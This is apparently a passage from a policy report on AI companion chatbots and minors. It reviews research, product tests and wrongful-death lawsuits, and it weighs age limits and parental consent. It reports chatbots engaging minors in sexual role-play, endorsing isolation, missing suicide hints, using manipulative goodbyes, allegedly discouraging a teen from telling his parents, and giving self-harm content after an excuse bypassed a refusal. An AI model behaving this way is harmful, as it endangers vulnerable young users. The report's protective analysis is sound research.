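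Among the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues read, 24 described damaged relationships or growing isolation and 16 described abandoned hobbies. But in 18 posts, teenagers said they used Character.AI less once they had new friends, a partner or other things to do. A lack of friends may be a reason teenagers use a companion as well as a result of using one.

If a one-off survey finds that students who confide in chatbots are lonelier than their classmates, it can't show whether the loneliness came first. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes this point about companionship research in general, including a study of Danish high-school students.

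*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and then 439 of them again about a year later. By the second survey, people who were more involved with the chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

The effect was tiny. A user whose involvement was one standard deviation above average, higher than about five users in six, would score about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being because of less time with other people. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't fully establish whether the involvement or the loss of company came first, since they measured time with other people only in the second survey. Someone who moved to a new city between the surveys might have lost touch with friends and then talked to Character.AI more. More than 60% of the original participants also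 dropped out, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. The study wasn't designed to examine teenagers, who might gain or lose more because they are still learning how to make friends.

### Lost sleep

The evidence on sleep is even thinner. A few of the teenagers on Reddit wrote that they stayed up talking to characters or that their sleep had suffered. Nagata and colleagues cite research that found more sleep problems among adolescents with problematic AI use, but poor sleepers may have more time to chat. Rutgers' *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026) says only that AI use "may displace" sleep and physical activity.

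Companions very likely keep some teenagers awake. They are available at 2 a.m., when friends are asleep, and an unfinished story can tempt a user to send one more message. But no one seems to have measured how much sleep young users lose, or whether they lose more to companions than to video games. Parental consent would also address the problem only indirectly. Keeping the phone out of the bedroom, which the Council later supported 8–0, would stop late-night chats with any app.

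### Distorted expectations of other people

The fullest academic account of this worry is a 2026 article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* by Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and four co-authors, two of them high-school students aged 16 and 17. The article describes two dangers, according to Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026).

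One proposed risk is relational displacement, in which a teenager talks to AI instead of having a difficult conversation with a person. For example, a girl who has argued with her boyfriend might ask a chatbot whether she was right, and never learn how to make up with him. A second is maladaptive relational learning. An AI companion answers at once and usually agrees, so she may come to expect the same of her boyfriend and feel rejected when he is busy or disagrees.

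The article is a peer-reviewed commentary, according to Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026). It draws on developmental psychology and conversations with teenagers, but doesn't measure how AI companions affect relationships. Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study using data from their phones. The study could provide much better evidence, but that will take time.

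In the webinar, Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist, described several ways companions might harm social development. One was that a companion needs nothing from a child, so the child gets no practice at helping it or compromising with it. But she said there was "very little research" on how AI may disrupt this learning, and that she was speculating so that people could be prepared.

The closest experimental evidence is research, cited by Nagata and colleagues, in which a single exchange with a flattering AI made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict. That supports part of Ha's argument, but a change in attitude after one exchange may not last. Some teenagers on Reddit wrote that Character.AI had distorted their ideas about love and relationships, though they already regretted using it.

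The argument's strength must depend on how much a teenager uses a companion. It is persuasive for someone who spends whole weekends with one, but much weaker for a boy who sees his friends every day and chats to a character on the bus home.

### Sexual content

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* provides evidence that young users encounter sexual content they didn't ask for. It draws on 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably by teenagers, which included complaints about characters that drifted into unwanted romantic or sexual roles. For example, a user might set up a character as a friend and find that it keeps flirting. The paper also cites earlier studies in which sexual exchanges continued after a user said they were a minor.

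Neither the posts nor Common Sense Media's survey can show how often this happens. About a third of the companion users in that survey had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, but Robb said it was hard to tell why.

Companies' own rules were also patchy. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) examined the published policies of 15 companion platforms, excluding platforms with pornographic content. Only eight had a policy on sexual content, compared with nine of ten general-purpose chatbots.

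In 17 of the 318 posts about Character.AI, teenagers said they had stopped using the site because its filters had become too strict, an outcome that parents worried about dependence may welcome. One teenager was annoyed that the site blocked even hugs.

No study has followed minors to measure the effects of sexual role-play with an AI companion. This gap matters less than the others. Few people would ask for a long-term study before stopping an adult from sending sexual messages to a 13-year-old, and it is hard to see why a company should be allowed to sell software that sends them.

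### Dangerous advice

Brewster and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to a teenager in a crisis. One researcher posed as an adolescent and presented 25 popular chatbots with three situations: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and drug or alcohol use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

| Share of conversations in which the chatbot… | 15 companions | 10 general-purpose chatbots |
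|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately by clinical standards | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Received the top rating for empathy | 42.2% | 93.3% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more care | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |

Companions did much worse than general-purpose chatbots on every measure, even empathy, which is a large part of what their makers sell. This somewhat supports the Council's decision to single companions out, and counts against JCOTS's view that the distinction isn't meaningful for policy. But general-purpose chatbots still failed to respond appropriately in one conversation in six, and more children use them.

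The test was small, with only one conversation per chatbot about each situation. Another attempt might have gone differently, but the gap is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. Nine of the 15 companion platforms officially excluded under-18s, although a false birth date is often enough to get in. Brewster and colleagues finished their analysis in July 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models, so today's figures could be quite different.

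Companion and therapy chatbots have also endorsed harmful ideas. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested ten of them on harmful proposals from fictional teenagers in distress. Children and Screens reports in its tip sheet that nine supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact. When a fictional girl said she wanted to join her AI friends in eternity, three supported her, apparently without detecting the reference to suicide.

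The second result is an example of a wider weakness. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research and found that newer chatbots respond much better to a plain statement of suicidal intent, but still struggle with hints spread across several messages. Teenagers often talk in hints. An excuse can also get around a chatbot's refusal. When researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old who self-harmed, ChatGPT gave harmful content 44% of the time. After refusing a question, it often answered when the researchers said the information was for a friend or a school presentation.

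Some results are better. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* tested two chatbots on eating, weight and appearance. When a fictional adolescent kept asking how to lose weight fast, the chatbots sympathised but explained why losing weight fast was a bad idea at that age.

All these tests used invented teenagers. Zuromski and colleagues found no study of real conversations between distressed young people and chatbots, and no research that followed young users to see whether chatbots changed their risk of suicide. They also question whether giving out a helpline number helps much. In one interview study of adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none had called the helpline the chatbot suggested.

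Weigle's list also included "AI psychosis". Nagata and colleagues found mostly case reports, theories and one-off surveys on this. In one survey of 1,003 young adults, those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. That could mean AI worsens delusions, or that people who are becoming ill are drawn to it. Nagata and colleagues conclude that AI may shape or amplify psychotic experiences, but they don't treat it as a direct cause.

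### Comfort, practice and support

In the Common Sense Media survey, 39% of teenagers who used companions said they had practised skills with a companion and then used them in real life. Robb's examples included starting a conversation, expressing emotions, giving advice and apologising. This is the best direct evidence of a social benefit in minors, but it has about the same weakness as the Reddit evidence of harm. The survey relied on teenagers' own accounts and had no comparison group, so it does not show whether they would have done these things without a companion.

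*General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey, of 24,132 students in England, but it covers general-purpose chatbots rather than companions. Only 2.7% had used such AI for their mental health in the past year, and 56% of those who rated it found it helpful. Of the users, 92% had also used other support, but 63% still wanted more support. Use was concentrated among minority and more vulnerable groups. Desmond Patton worried that young people like these would lose a private first step. The survey suggests that they do use AI, but that most have already turned to someone or something else.

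Some of the Reddit posts describe companions as a lifeline. One teenager, who had left school at 15 and seen many therapists, wrote that everything changed after finding Character.AI. Adults have given similar accounts. In a Stanford survey of Replika users, reported by Scientific American, 3% said the app had directly helped them avoid suicide. Researchers can't verify these accounts or accounts of an app ruining someone's life, so it would be inconsistent to believe only one kind.

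Claims about autistic children are based on robots rather than companion apps. *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth*, Children and Screens' research summary from October 2026, says that programmes using robots may improve autistic children's social interaction and communication, but may also reinforce avoidance of difficult social situations. A therapist usually plans and supervises such programmes, whereas a child uses a companion app alone.

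### A randomised trial in adults

A randomised trial gives better evidence of cause than any of these surveys, because researchers assign people at random to use the companion or not. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, recruited 183 people aged 18 to 72 (average age 34). They assigned some to chat with Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and the rest to play word games for the same time.

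Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who had wanted more social contact tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a bigger impact on their interactions with other people. The measure of impact counted both helpful and harmful changes. Participants were not randomly assigned to see Replika as humanlike, so this link is weaker evidence of cause than the comparison between the two groups.

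Guingrich and Graziano followed up with the participants four weeks after the trial and reported that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 2026). This suggests that not everyone who tries a companion forms a habit of using it.

The trial doesn't provide much evidence about teenagers for either side. It had no participants under 18, and most participants hadn't sought out a companion; the researchers paid them to use one. Using a companion for ten minutes a day over three weeks is also very different from using one for long evenings over a year. A trial of 183 people could easily miss a small average effect, or a severe effect on one person in a hundred.

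The trial found no benefit, which matters as much as its finding no harm. The UK's Chief Scientific Adviser wrote that companions can support well-being, and cited an earlier paper by Guingrich and Graziano about how people perceive chatbots' social benefits. Their trial is a better test of that claim, and it found no improvement.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer, Juliana Peralta and Adam Raine

Marc Potenza cited reports of teenage suicides as one of his reasons for voting yes. Three cases have influenced the debate most, two involving an AI companion and one involving a general-purpose chatbot.

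Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, mainly one based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbot had engaged in sexual conversations with him, that he had become withdrawn and dependent on it, and that in their last exchange it had urged him to come home to it.

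In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. A court at that stage assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether it would justify a claim, so the ruling didn't decide what caused Setzer's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case, along with lawsuits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They didn't disclose the terms.

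Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after using Character.AI. Her parents sued in September 2025, alleging that she had repeatedly told a character about her suicidal thoughts, that the app neither directed her to help nor alerted an adult, and that characters had sent her sexual messages.

Adam Raine, 16, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. OpenAI's moderation system flagged his messages hundreds of times. After his death, his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts and had offered to write a suicide note. Zuromski and colleagues describe the case in the same way. In its response that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

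OpenAI also pointed out that its terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. Raine was therefore already subject to a form of consent requirement, but it wasn't enforced. Brewster and colleagues found similar policies for ten of the 25 chatbots they examined, including four of the 15 companions. The Council's rule would have covered Setzer and Peralta, but probably not Raine, because OpenAI didn't design ChatGPT as a companion.

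JCOTS reports that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025, and that the *New York Times* had documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year. The people harmed included adults as well as minors, and had generally used a chatbot for intimacy, romance or mental health support.

### What a single case can show about cause

A case like Raine's can provide a record of what the software wrote and when, which surveys lack. If the logs show that a chatbot discouraged a suicidal boy from talking to his parents, the product failed badly, whatever else was happening in his life, and a company can't dismiss that failure by saying more research is needed.

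No one can tell from the logs what would have happened without the chatbot. A teenager may have turned to it because he was already depressed, and it could then have made things worse, made no difference, or delayed his death. A court can weigh his medical history, his messages and the testimony of people who knew him, and conclude that the company shares responsibility without finding that the chatbot was the only cause. A settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot contributed to the death, since companies and families sometimes settle to avoid a trial or end one.

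Cases also can't show how much companions raise the risk for teenagers in general. Most US teenagers now use chatbots, so many of those who die by suicide will have used one, even if chatbots have no effect. Researchers would have to compare teenagers who use chatbots with similar teenagers who don't. Even a large study might not detect an effect, because suicide is rare. Conversations with a companion that end with a teenager deciding to live are also unlikely to lead to lawsuits or news reports.

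Together, the cases and the product tests are still enough to support Potenza's precautionary argument, but not the stronger claim that AI companions are increasing teenage suicide.

### Which risks have direct evidence in minors

The evidence from minors is mostly about what teenagers have seen or what they say has happened to them. Evidence about what AI companions cause comes almost entirely from adults. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review of research on people of all ages, takes a similar position, concluding that dependence and lost human contact are documented in some groups of users but have not yet been measured as effects across the population.

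| Risk | Direct evidence in minors | Evidence from adults or users in general | What still rests on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Teenagers' accounts of being unable to stop | Manipulative goodbyes briefly prolong a chat | How common it is, and whether companions cause it |
| Lost company | Teenagers' accounts, and a survey of how they divide their time | Heavier users spend slightly less time with people | Whether the companion or the loneliness came first |
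| Lost sleep | Teenagers' accounts, and links in one-off surveys | Little on companions specifically | How much sleep companions cost |
| Distorted expectations | A few teenagers' accounts | Flattery makes people surer that they are right | Any lasting effect on relationships |
| Sexual content | Teenagers' accounts of unwanted role-play | Not needed to show exposure | How often it happens, and its later effects |
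| Dangerous advice | Allegations and chat records in lawsuits | Tests with invented teenagers show what products will say | How often real teenagers receive such advice and act on it |

The evidence of harm is strongest for sexual content and dangerous advice, because a single transcript can prove that a product is capable of producing them. It is weakest for distorted expectations. The evidence for dependence and loss of human company falls in between, because some teenagers plainly experience them but nobody knows how many, or how those teenagers would have fared without an AI companion.

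## At what age young people can judge the risk

Since nobody knows how large most of the harms are, much depends on the age at which young people can weigh an uncertain risk without help. The Council's majority put it at 18, and Ellen Wartella suggested 12 or 13. Research on adolescent judgement doesn't clearly favour either answer, mainly because the ability to think a decision through matures years before the ability to hold back when excited or upset.

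### Reasoning and self-control

Psychologists call calm deliberation *cold cognition*, and thinking under strong emotion, time pressure or social pressure *hot cognition*. A 15-year-old may explain sensibly on a calm afternoon why she shouldn't message her ex-boyfriend, but still message him at midnight when she is upset.

*Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) is the largest comparison of reasoning ability and self-restraint, which the researchers called psychosocial maturity. They tested 5,227 people aged 10–30 in eleven countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the US. They measured reasoning ability with tests of working memory, verbal fluency and repeating strings of digits backwards. They measured self-restraint with a questionnaire about resisting friends' influence and three tasks: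 choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later, learning to avoid losing decks in a card game, and solving a puzzle while a computer timed the pause before the first move.

Reasoning ability rose steeply from the age of 10 and changed little after 16. Self-restraint kept rising and reached adult levels only after 18, and in the US it levelled off when people were in their twenties. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* reports that an earlier study of more than 900 people had found much the same.

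The result on reasoning is stronger than the one on self-restraint. Self-restraint showed no significant age pattern in Jordan or Kenya, so culture may affect it considerably, or the tests may not measure it equally well everywhere. Age also explained no more than about 9% of the differences in self-restraint between people, so many 15-year-olds must have outscored many adults. Icenogle and colleagues recruited participants through flyers and newspaper advertisements in cities, and compared people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people as they grew up.

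The usual explanation for adolescent risk-taking is that the brain's reward system becomes more sensitive at puberty, while the regions that control impulses mature later. Stanford Law School's *No Single Age Fits All* notes that critics consider this model too simple. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions*, a 2025 systematic review, found inconsistent results on risky decisions, though it examined stages of puberty rather than age.

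### Competence in hospitals and courts

Memory tests do not closely resemble real decisions. Weithorn and Campbell (1982), in *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, used a more realistic test, giving 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 medical dilemmas about imaginary patients with diabetes, epilepsy, depression or bed-wetting. *Withholding life-sustaining treatment* (Doig and Burgess, 2000) reports that the 14-year-olds did not differ significantly from the two adult groups in understanding the information or reasoning about it. The nine-year-olds did worse on both, although their preferences were mostly reasonable.

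This study is good support for letting 14-year-olds make some decisions, but it had so few people at each age that it could have missed a real difference, and nobody in it was ill or frightened. Woolard, Reppucci and Redding (1996) called the evidence on children's capacities, including this study, "fragile".

Later research on actual patients put the age even lower. Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015), in *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, drew on structured interviews with 161 young patients about joining clinical research. The interviews tested whether a child understood the study and what it would mean for them, could reason about it and could state a choice. With experts' judgements as the standard, children were generally competent from about 11.2 years and generally not competent at 9.6 or younger.

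That is very close to Wartella's 12 or 13. But Hein and colleagues recommend that a parent also consent until the child reaches adulthood. They think a 12-year-old who can decide competently still needs a parent's guidance, partly because her goals and values may change. For AI companions, both the child and the parent would have to consent, and the Council's majority would have little reason to object.

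Young people do less well in court. Grisso (2003) compared 927 adolescents, some of them in detention, with 466 young adults on the abilities a defendant needs to stand trial. Those aged 15 and younger performed worse than the adults. Adolescents were also more likely to comply with authority in their choices, for example about plea agreements. Pressure may explain part of the gap between these results and the medical ones, since a hospital researcher usually gives a child time and information, whereas a prosecutor's offer puts a defendant under pressure.

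Douglas Diekema, a paediatric ethicist, objected to the medical studies in *Ethical challenges in assessing adolescents decision making capacity*, telling Relias Media that even adolescents who have the ability to make decisions "often don't use it".

### Starting to use a companion and continuing

A teenager can decide calmly to open a companion account, for example to practise Spanish, much as a patient can decide calmly whether to join a medical study. But Hein and colleagues attribute the calmness of research decisions to the information children receive, the time they have to consider it and the chance to talk to their parents. A companion's sign-up page usually provides none of these and takes a couple of minutes to complete. Some teenagers also sign up because they are lonely or distressed, as the Reddit posts about Character.AI show.

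Young people may lack the information to judge the risk more than the ability to reason about it. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, only 35% of children aged 9–17 knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Those who said they knew a lot about AI did hardly better, at 37%. The survey did not include adults, many of whom might also have got it wrong.

Younger teenagers are also more trusting. About half of the teenagers in Robb and Mann's 2025 survey distrusted companions' information and advice, but 13- and 14-year-olds were seven percentage points more trusting than older teens, according to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025). The gap is modest, but it counts against Wartella's limit, since a 13-year-old would be deciding alone at the age when teenagers are most trusting.

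A law could help young people decide calmly whether to start using an AI companion by requiring a plain explanation of the risks and a day's wait before the first chat, but neither would help much with later decisions. A girl who has argued with her best friend may be in bed at one in the morning when she gets a message from the character asking her not to go. She is tired and upset when she decides whether to keep chatting, and she will probably face a similar choice the next night. The way she uses the companion may also have changed since she started. JCOTS describes a six-month study in which conversations that began with a task often became intimate, leaving some users dependent or isolated.

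Common Sense Media's survey found no evidence that teenagers grow out of such difficulties by 17. It counted children as showing signs of dependency if they would find a month without AI hard, struggled to do homework without it, or sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. The share rose from 25% of AI users aged 9–12 to 28% at 13–15 and 36% at 16–17. These figures don't show that 17-year-olds have less self-control than younger children, because older teenagers use AI more, and needing it for homework is different from being attached to a character. But they suggest that a rule that ends at 13 would not cover the ages when these signs are most common.

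These differences support separate rules for access and for features. Icenogle and colleagues propose an age boundary of 16 for decisions made without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and 18 or older for decisions where immaturity may distort judgement. Under this approach, a 16-year-old could open her own companion account, but the company would have to switch off late-night notifications and messages urging her to stay when she says goodbye until she was at least 18.

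The majority could object that the two decisions aren't separate, because a teenager who never opens an account never has to resist a character at one in the morning. That is true, and it is the best argument for a parental veto at 16 or 17. But if self-control is the standard, 18 is too low, since Americans' self-restraint keeps improving into their twenties. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with companions' goodbyes showed that adults are susceptible to manipulative ones too. It would make more sense to ban manipulative goodbyes for everyone than to look for an age at which people can resist them.

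### Where 13, 16 and 18 came from

The age of 18 comes mostly from decisions about adulthood in general. Britain lowered its age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970. The US gave 18-year-olds the vote by constitutional amendment in 1971, in large part because of the argument that men the army could send to Vietnam should have a say in the war. Naomi Baron's reason for 18, the end of high school, is more relevant to AI companions than that history.

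Ed Markey, who helped write COPPA, the US children's privacy law of 1998, later said he had wanted a limit of 16 and settled for 13 as a compromise. Hollywood had already used the same age in its PG-13 rating, introduced in 1984 after complaints about violence in films that children could see. Neither choice was based on a test of what a 13-year-old can judge.

The age of 16 has a similarly political origin in Europe. The EU's data protection law lets young people consent to online services themselves from 16, but each country can set the age as low as 13. The European Commission had proposed 13, and negotiators raised it late in the process. Australia has since set 16 as the minimum age for social media accounts, and Britain's restrictions for under-16s are due to start in spring 2027, according to Stanford Law School. Sixteen happens to be the age at which reasoning ability levelled off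 in Icenogle and colleagues' study, so it has better support than 13 or 18, at least for calm decisions.

Age limits for medical consent depend a lot on convention. Hein and colleagues note that young people can make some healthcare decisions from 12 in the Netherlands and 15 in Denmark, but must wait until 18 in some other countries. Dutch and Danish children presumably mature at about the same age. Icenogle and colleagues had to ask parents' permission to test anyone under 18, except in Sweden, where the limit was lower.

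JCOTS concludes that age thresholds in online law have "little definitive support from child development research". Livingstone and Sylwander (2025) argue in *Conceptualizing age‐appropriate social media to support children's digital futures* that such rules often rest on outdated models in which all children pass through fixed stages at fixed ages. They want developmental psychologists to examine proposed thresholds before governments adopt them.

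### How well age tracks maturity

The American Psychological Association (APA), the main US professional body for psychologists, defines adolescence as ages 10 to 25 in its 2025 health advisory on AI. The APA warns that age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity or psychological competence", according to the UNC School of Education. The advisory lists temperament, neurodiversity, isolation, trauma and mental health among the reasons two adolescents may react differently to the same content. A settled 14-year-old with close friends may be safer with a companion than a depressed 17-year-old.

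*Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 children aged 11 to 18 and tested their impulse control, risk-taking and handling of emotion. The researchers could estimate a child's age to within about ten months from the scores alone. So age separates 12-year-olds from 16-year-olds in maturity fairly well, but it is much less useful for comparing two children in the same school year. Boys in advanced puberty, for example, scored as less mature than others their age.

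The alternative is to assess each child, as most Canadian provinces and Switzerland do for medical consent. But a companion company can hardly hold a structured interview with every 14-year-old who downloads its app. Parental consent is an easier substitute because it relies on someone who knows the child, though it is not a neutral test. Hein and colleagues found that parents were more likely than experts to judge their own child competent.

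### A graduated scheme

Between one age for everyone and an assessment of each child, lawmakers could relax the rules in steps. The idea has a basis in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which refers to children's "evolving capacities". *Principle 4*, guidance on age-appropriate digital products, explains this as a gradual transfer of decisions from parents to the child as the child's understanding grows. For AI companions, the steps might look like this:

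| Age | Who decides on access | What happens to features |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | A parent, through verifiable consent | Strictest defaults |
| 13–15 | The young person, but the company notifies a parent | Strong defaults that only a parent can relax |
| 16–17 | The young person alone | The user controls memory and time limits, but sexual role-play and manipulative goodbyes stay blocked |

This gradual approach fits the research better than a single limit. It requires consent at the ages when children reason least well, and keeps protections against emotionally charged decisions after a teenager can open her own account. She would also gain control in stages while she still lived at home, instead of all at once at 18. Wartella would get her age limit, Lauren Hale would get informed parents until 16, and Desmond Patton would get strong defaults.

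Companies already set limits that vary by age. According to Stanford Law School, TikTok stops sending notifications at 9 p.m. to users aged 13–15 and at 10 p.m. to those aged 16–17. The hours are guesses, since nobody knows how many notifications or how much screen time would harm a child of a given age. A legislature would also have to guess, and should expect to revise its numbers.

The 13–15 step is the hardest to defend. It begins at the age when teenagers most trust companions' advice, and Grisso's results suggest that young people of 15 and under are still weaker at making decisions under pressure. Under this scheme, Juliana Peralta, who was 13, and Sewell Setzer, who was 14, could both have opened accounts without permission, though their parents would have received a notice and the defaults should have blocked the sexual messages their families described. A legislature that gave these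 cases more weight could require consent until 16 instead of notice.

Notifying parents has the same drawback as Patton's opt-in, because the parents of a 15-year-old who isn't ready to come out would learn about his account.

Independent use from 16, however, ends parents' involvement at the age when signs of dependency are most common. Adam Raine was 16, so his parents would not have received a notice even if the scheme had covered ChatGPT. Protection for someone his age would depend on the fixed safeguards and on how well the software responded to a crisis.

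Each added age band also gives companies another age threshold to check. A company that has to tell minors from adults can tolerate some error by treating anyone who looks under 25 as a possible minor. It can't use so wide a margin to separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, and few of them have a driving licence to prove their age. The 5Rights Foundation argues in *Why the age debate in Europe is asking the wrong question* that services should concentrate on what they owe a user once they know the user is a child. A legislature could follow that advice by applying the same fixed safeguards to everyone under 18 and using the finer age bands only to decide when parents hear about an account or have to approve it. A 15-year-old who passed for 16 would then still have the safeguards, even though she would escape her parents' notice.

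## Whether asking parents protects children

A request for permission can protect a teenager only if it changes what her parents know or do and she doesn't bypass it. Lauren Hale and Colleen Kraft expected such requests to start conversations, while Desmond Patton expected them to encourage secrecy. No known trial has compared families who had to approve an AI companion with families who didn't. The closest evidence comes from surveys of parents, data on how many families use supervision tools, and older research on parental permission in schools and clinics.

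### What parents already know

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*, asked 1,458 US parents of 13- to 17-year-olds whether their teenager used AI chatbots. Of the parents, 51% said yes, 18% said no and about 30% weren't sure, while 64% of the teenagers themselves said yes.

Even if every parent who said yes was right, about one in five teenage users (13 of every 64) had a parent who didn't know. The true share is probably higher, since some parents may have said yes about a teenager who never used one. This is still much better than what Robbie Torney told senators in 2025, that only 37% of parents of teenage users knew. But a mother can know that her son uses ChatGPT for chemistry without knowing that he tells it about being bullied. Under a consent rule, she would at least learn which companion app he wanted to use.

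Just over half of the parents said they talked to their teenager about chatbots, and about four in ten had never done so. The conversation Hale hopes for already happens in many families. A rule would have to prompt it in the others, where parents may be less interested or less confident.

The survey also suggests how parents would answer a request. Only 18% of parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and fewer than a third with casual conversation, compared with about eight in ten for looking up information. If parents decided on that basis, a consent rule for AI companions would work as a ban in most homes. Some would relent when their own child asked, and others might approve an app without realising what it was for. Patton's worry about secrecy matters more the more often parents refuse.

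Lower-income parents were also more likely than better-off parents to accept their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, with three in ten doing so. But only 43% of parents in households earning under $30,000 had talked to their teenager about chatbots, compared with 56% in higher-income households. Character.AI is also more popular among teenagers from poorer families. A consent rule might therefore produce more approvals and fewer conversations in the families where children use companions most.

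### How many parents use the tools they have

Few parents turn on supervision when it is optional. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision enabled, according to unnamed sources in a *Washington Post* report covered by Social Media Today. According to an undated article carried by The Hill, fewer than 1% of under-age Snapchat users had parents who used its parental tools, and the share on Discord was even lower. Snapchat's tools include a switch that stops a child from chatting with its AI chatbot.

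Take-up may be improving. According to Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026), the number of supervised US teenagers more than doubled in a year. But if the share on Instagram was still below 10% at the start of that year, doubling it would leave most teenagers unsupervised.

These numbers strengthen the majority's case for a locked account, which requires every parent to decide. But many of those decisions would come from parents who had shown no interest in supervising. Some would think carefully once asked, and others would approve the app to stop their child's nagging.

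Besides lack of interest, another explanation is that parental controls can be hard to use. JCOTS points out that they leave parents to manage different features on many products, and people it interviewed said that some of those features don't work well for parents. In a response to a UK government consultation, Internet Matters (2026) reported that parents and children accept that they have a role in online safety but say they can't manage it alone.

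Even parents who set up the tools may learn less than they expect. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for teenagers in August 2026, which can alert a linked parent to dangerous chats. In the Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The tests produced two alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. The Institute is partly funded by AI companies, including makers of products it rates.

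If the test is right, a father who links his account might take a lack of alerts to mean that his daughter is fine, and watch her less closely than he would have without the system. Consent carries a similar risk, since a parent may assume that an app that asks for permission is reasonably safe.

### Rules, conversation and secrecy

Researchers who study children's media use distinguish *restrictive mediation*, in which parents set rules about what a child may use and for how long, from *active mediation*, in which parents discuss media with the child. A consent rule is restrictive, and Hale and Kraft hope it will lead to active mediation. In 2016, Kevin Collier and colleagues pooled 57 studies of parental mediation, mostly from before AI chatbots existed, and found only small links between either approach and children's media use or behaviour. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in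 such studies, because parents often impose rules after a problem appears.

Patton gets more support from research on how parents find things out. In 2000 the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr reported that parents of Swedish 14-year-olds learned about their children's lives mainly from what the children chose to tell them, and much less from rules or questioning. If that holds for AI companions, a rule that made a girl less willing to talk could deprive her parents of more information than the consent form gave them. But children who get on well with their parents also tell them more, so the finding doesn't show that rules make children tell their parents less.

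*Confidential Reproductive Health Services for Minors* (Jones and Boonstra, 2004), a review of US research on teenagers who visited family planning clinics, includes a closer test of whether parents' knowledge leads to conversation. In one study, 41% of girls on their first visit said their mother knew about it. That share rose to 58% after six months and 72% after 15 months, but the share who said they usually talked to their mother about sex and birth control stayed between 37% and 39%.

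Kraft could object that nobody had asked these mothers for permission, so they had no obvious occasion to raise the subject. Some had guessed about the visits instead of hearing about them from their daughters. A request from a companion app would at least raise the question with parent and child at the same time. Jones and Boonstra also found some evidence for her view. In surveys from the late 1970s, 9–18% of girls said that their parents didn't yet know about the clinic but that they would keep going even if the clinic had to notify them. Under a notification rule, those girls' parents would have found out.

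Teenagers say less when they think their parents will hear it. *Observational research with adolescents*, a paper on research ethics, argues against requiring parental permission for some studies. It supports this with a study of 12- to 17-year-olds in which only 1% would report suicidal thoughts to researchers who planned to tell their parents, fewer than under other conditions. For AI companions, this finding is a stronger argument against sending parents the content of chats than against asking them to approve an account.

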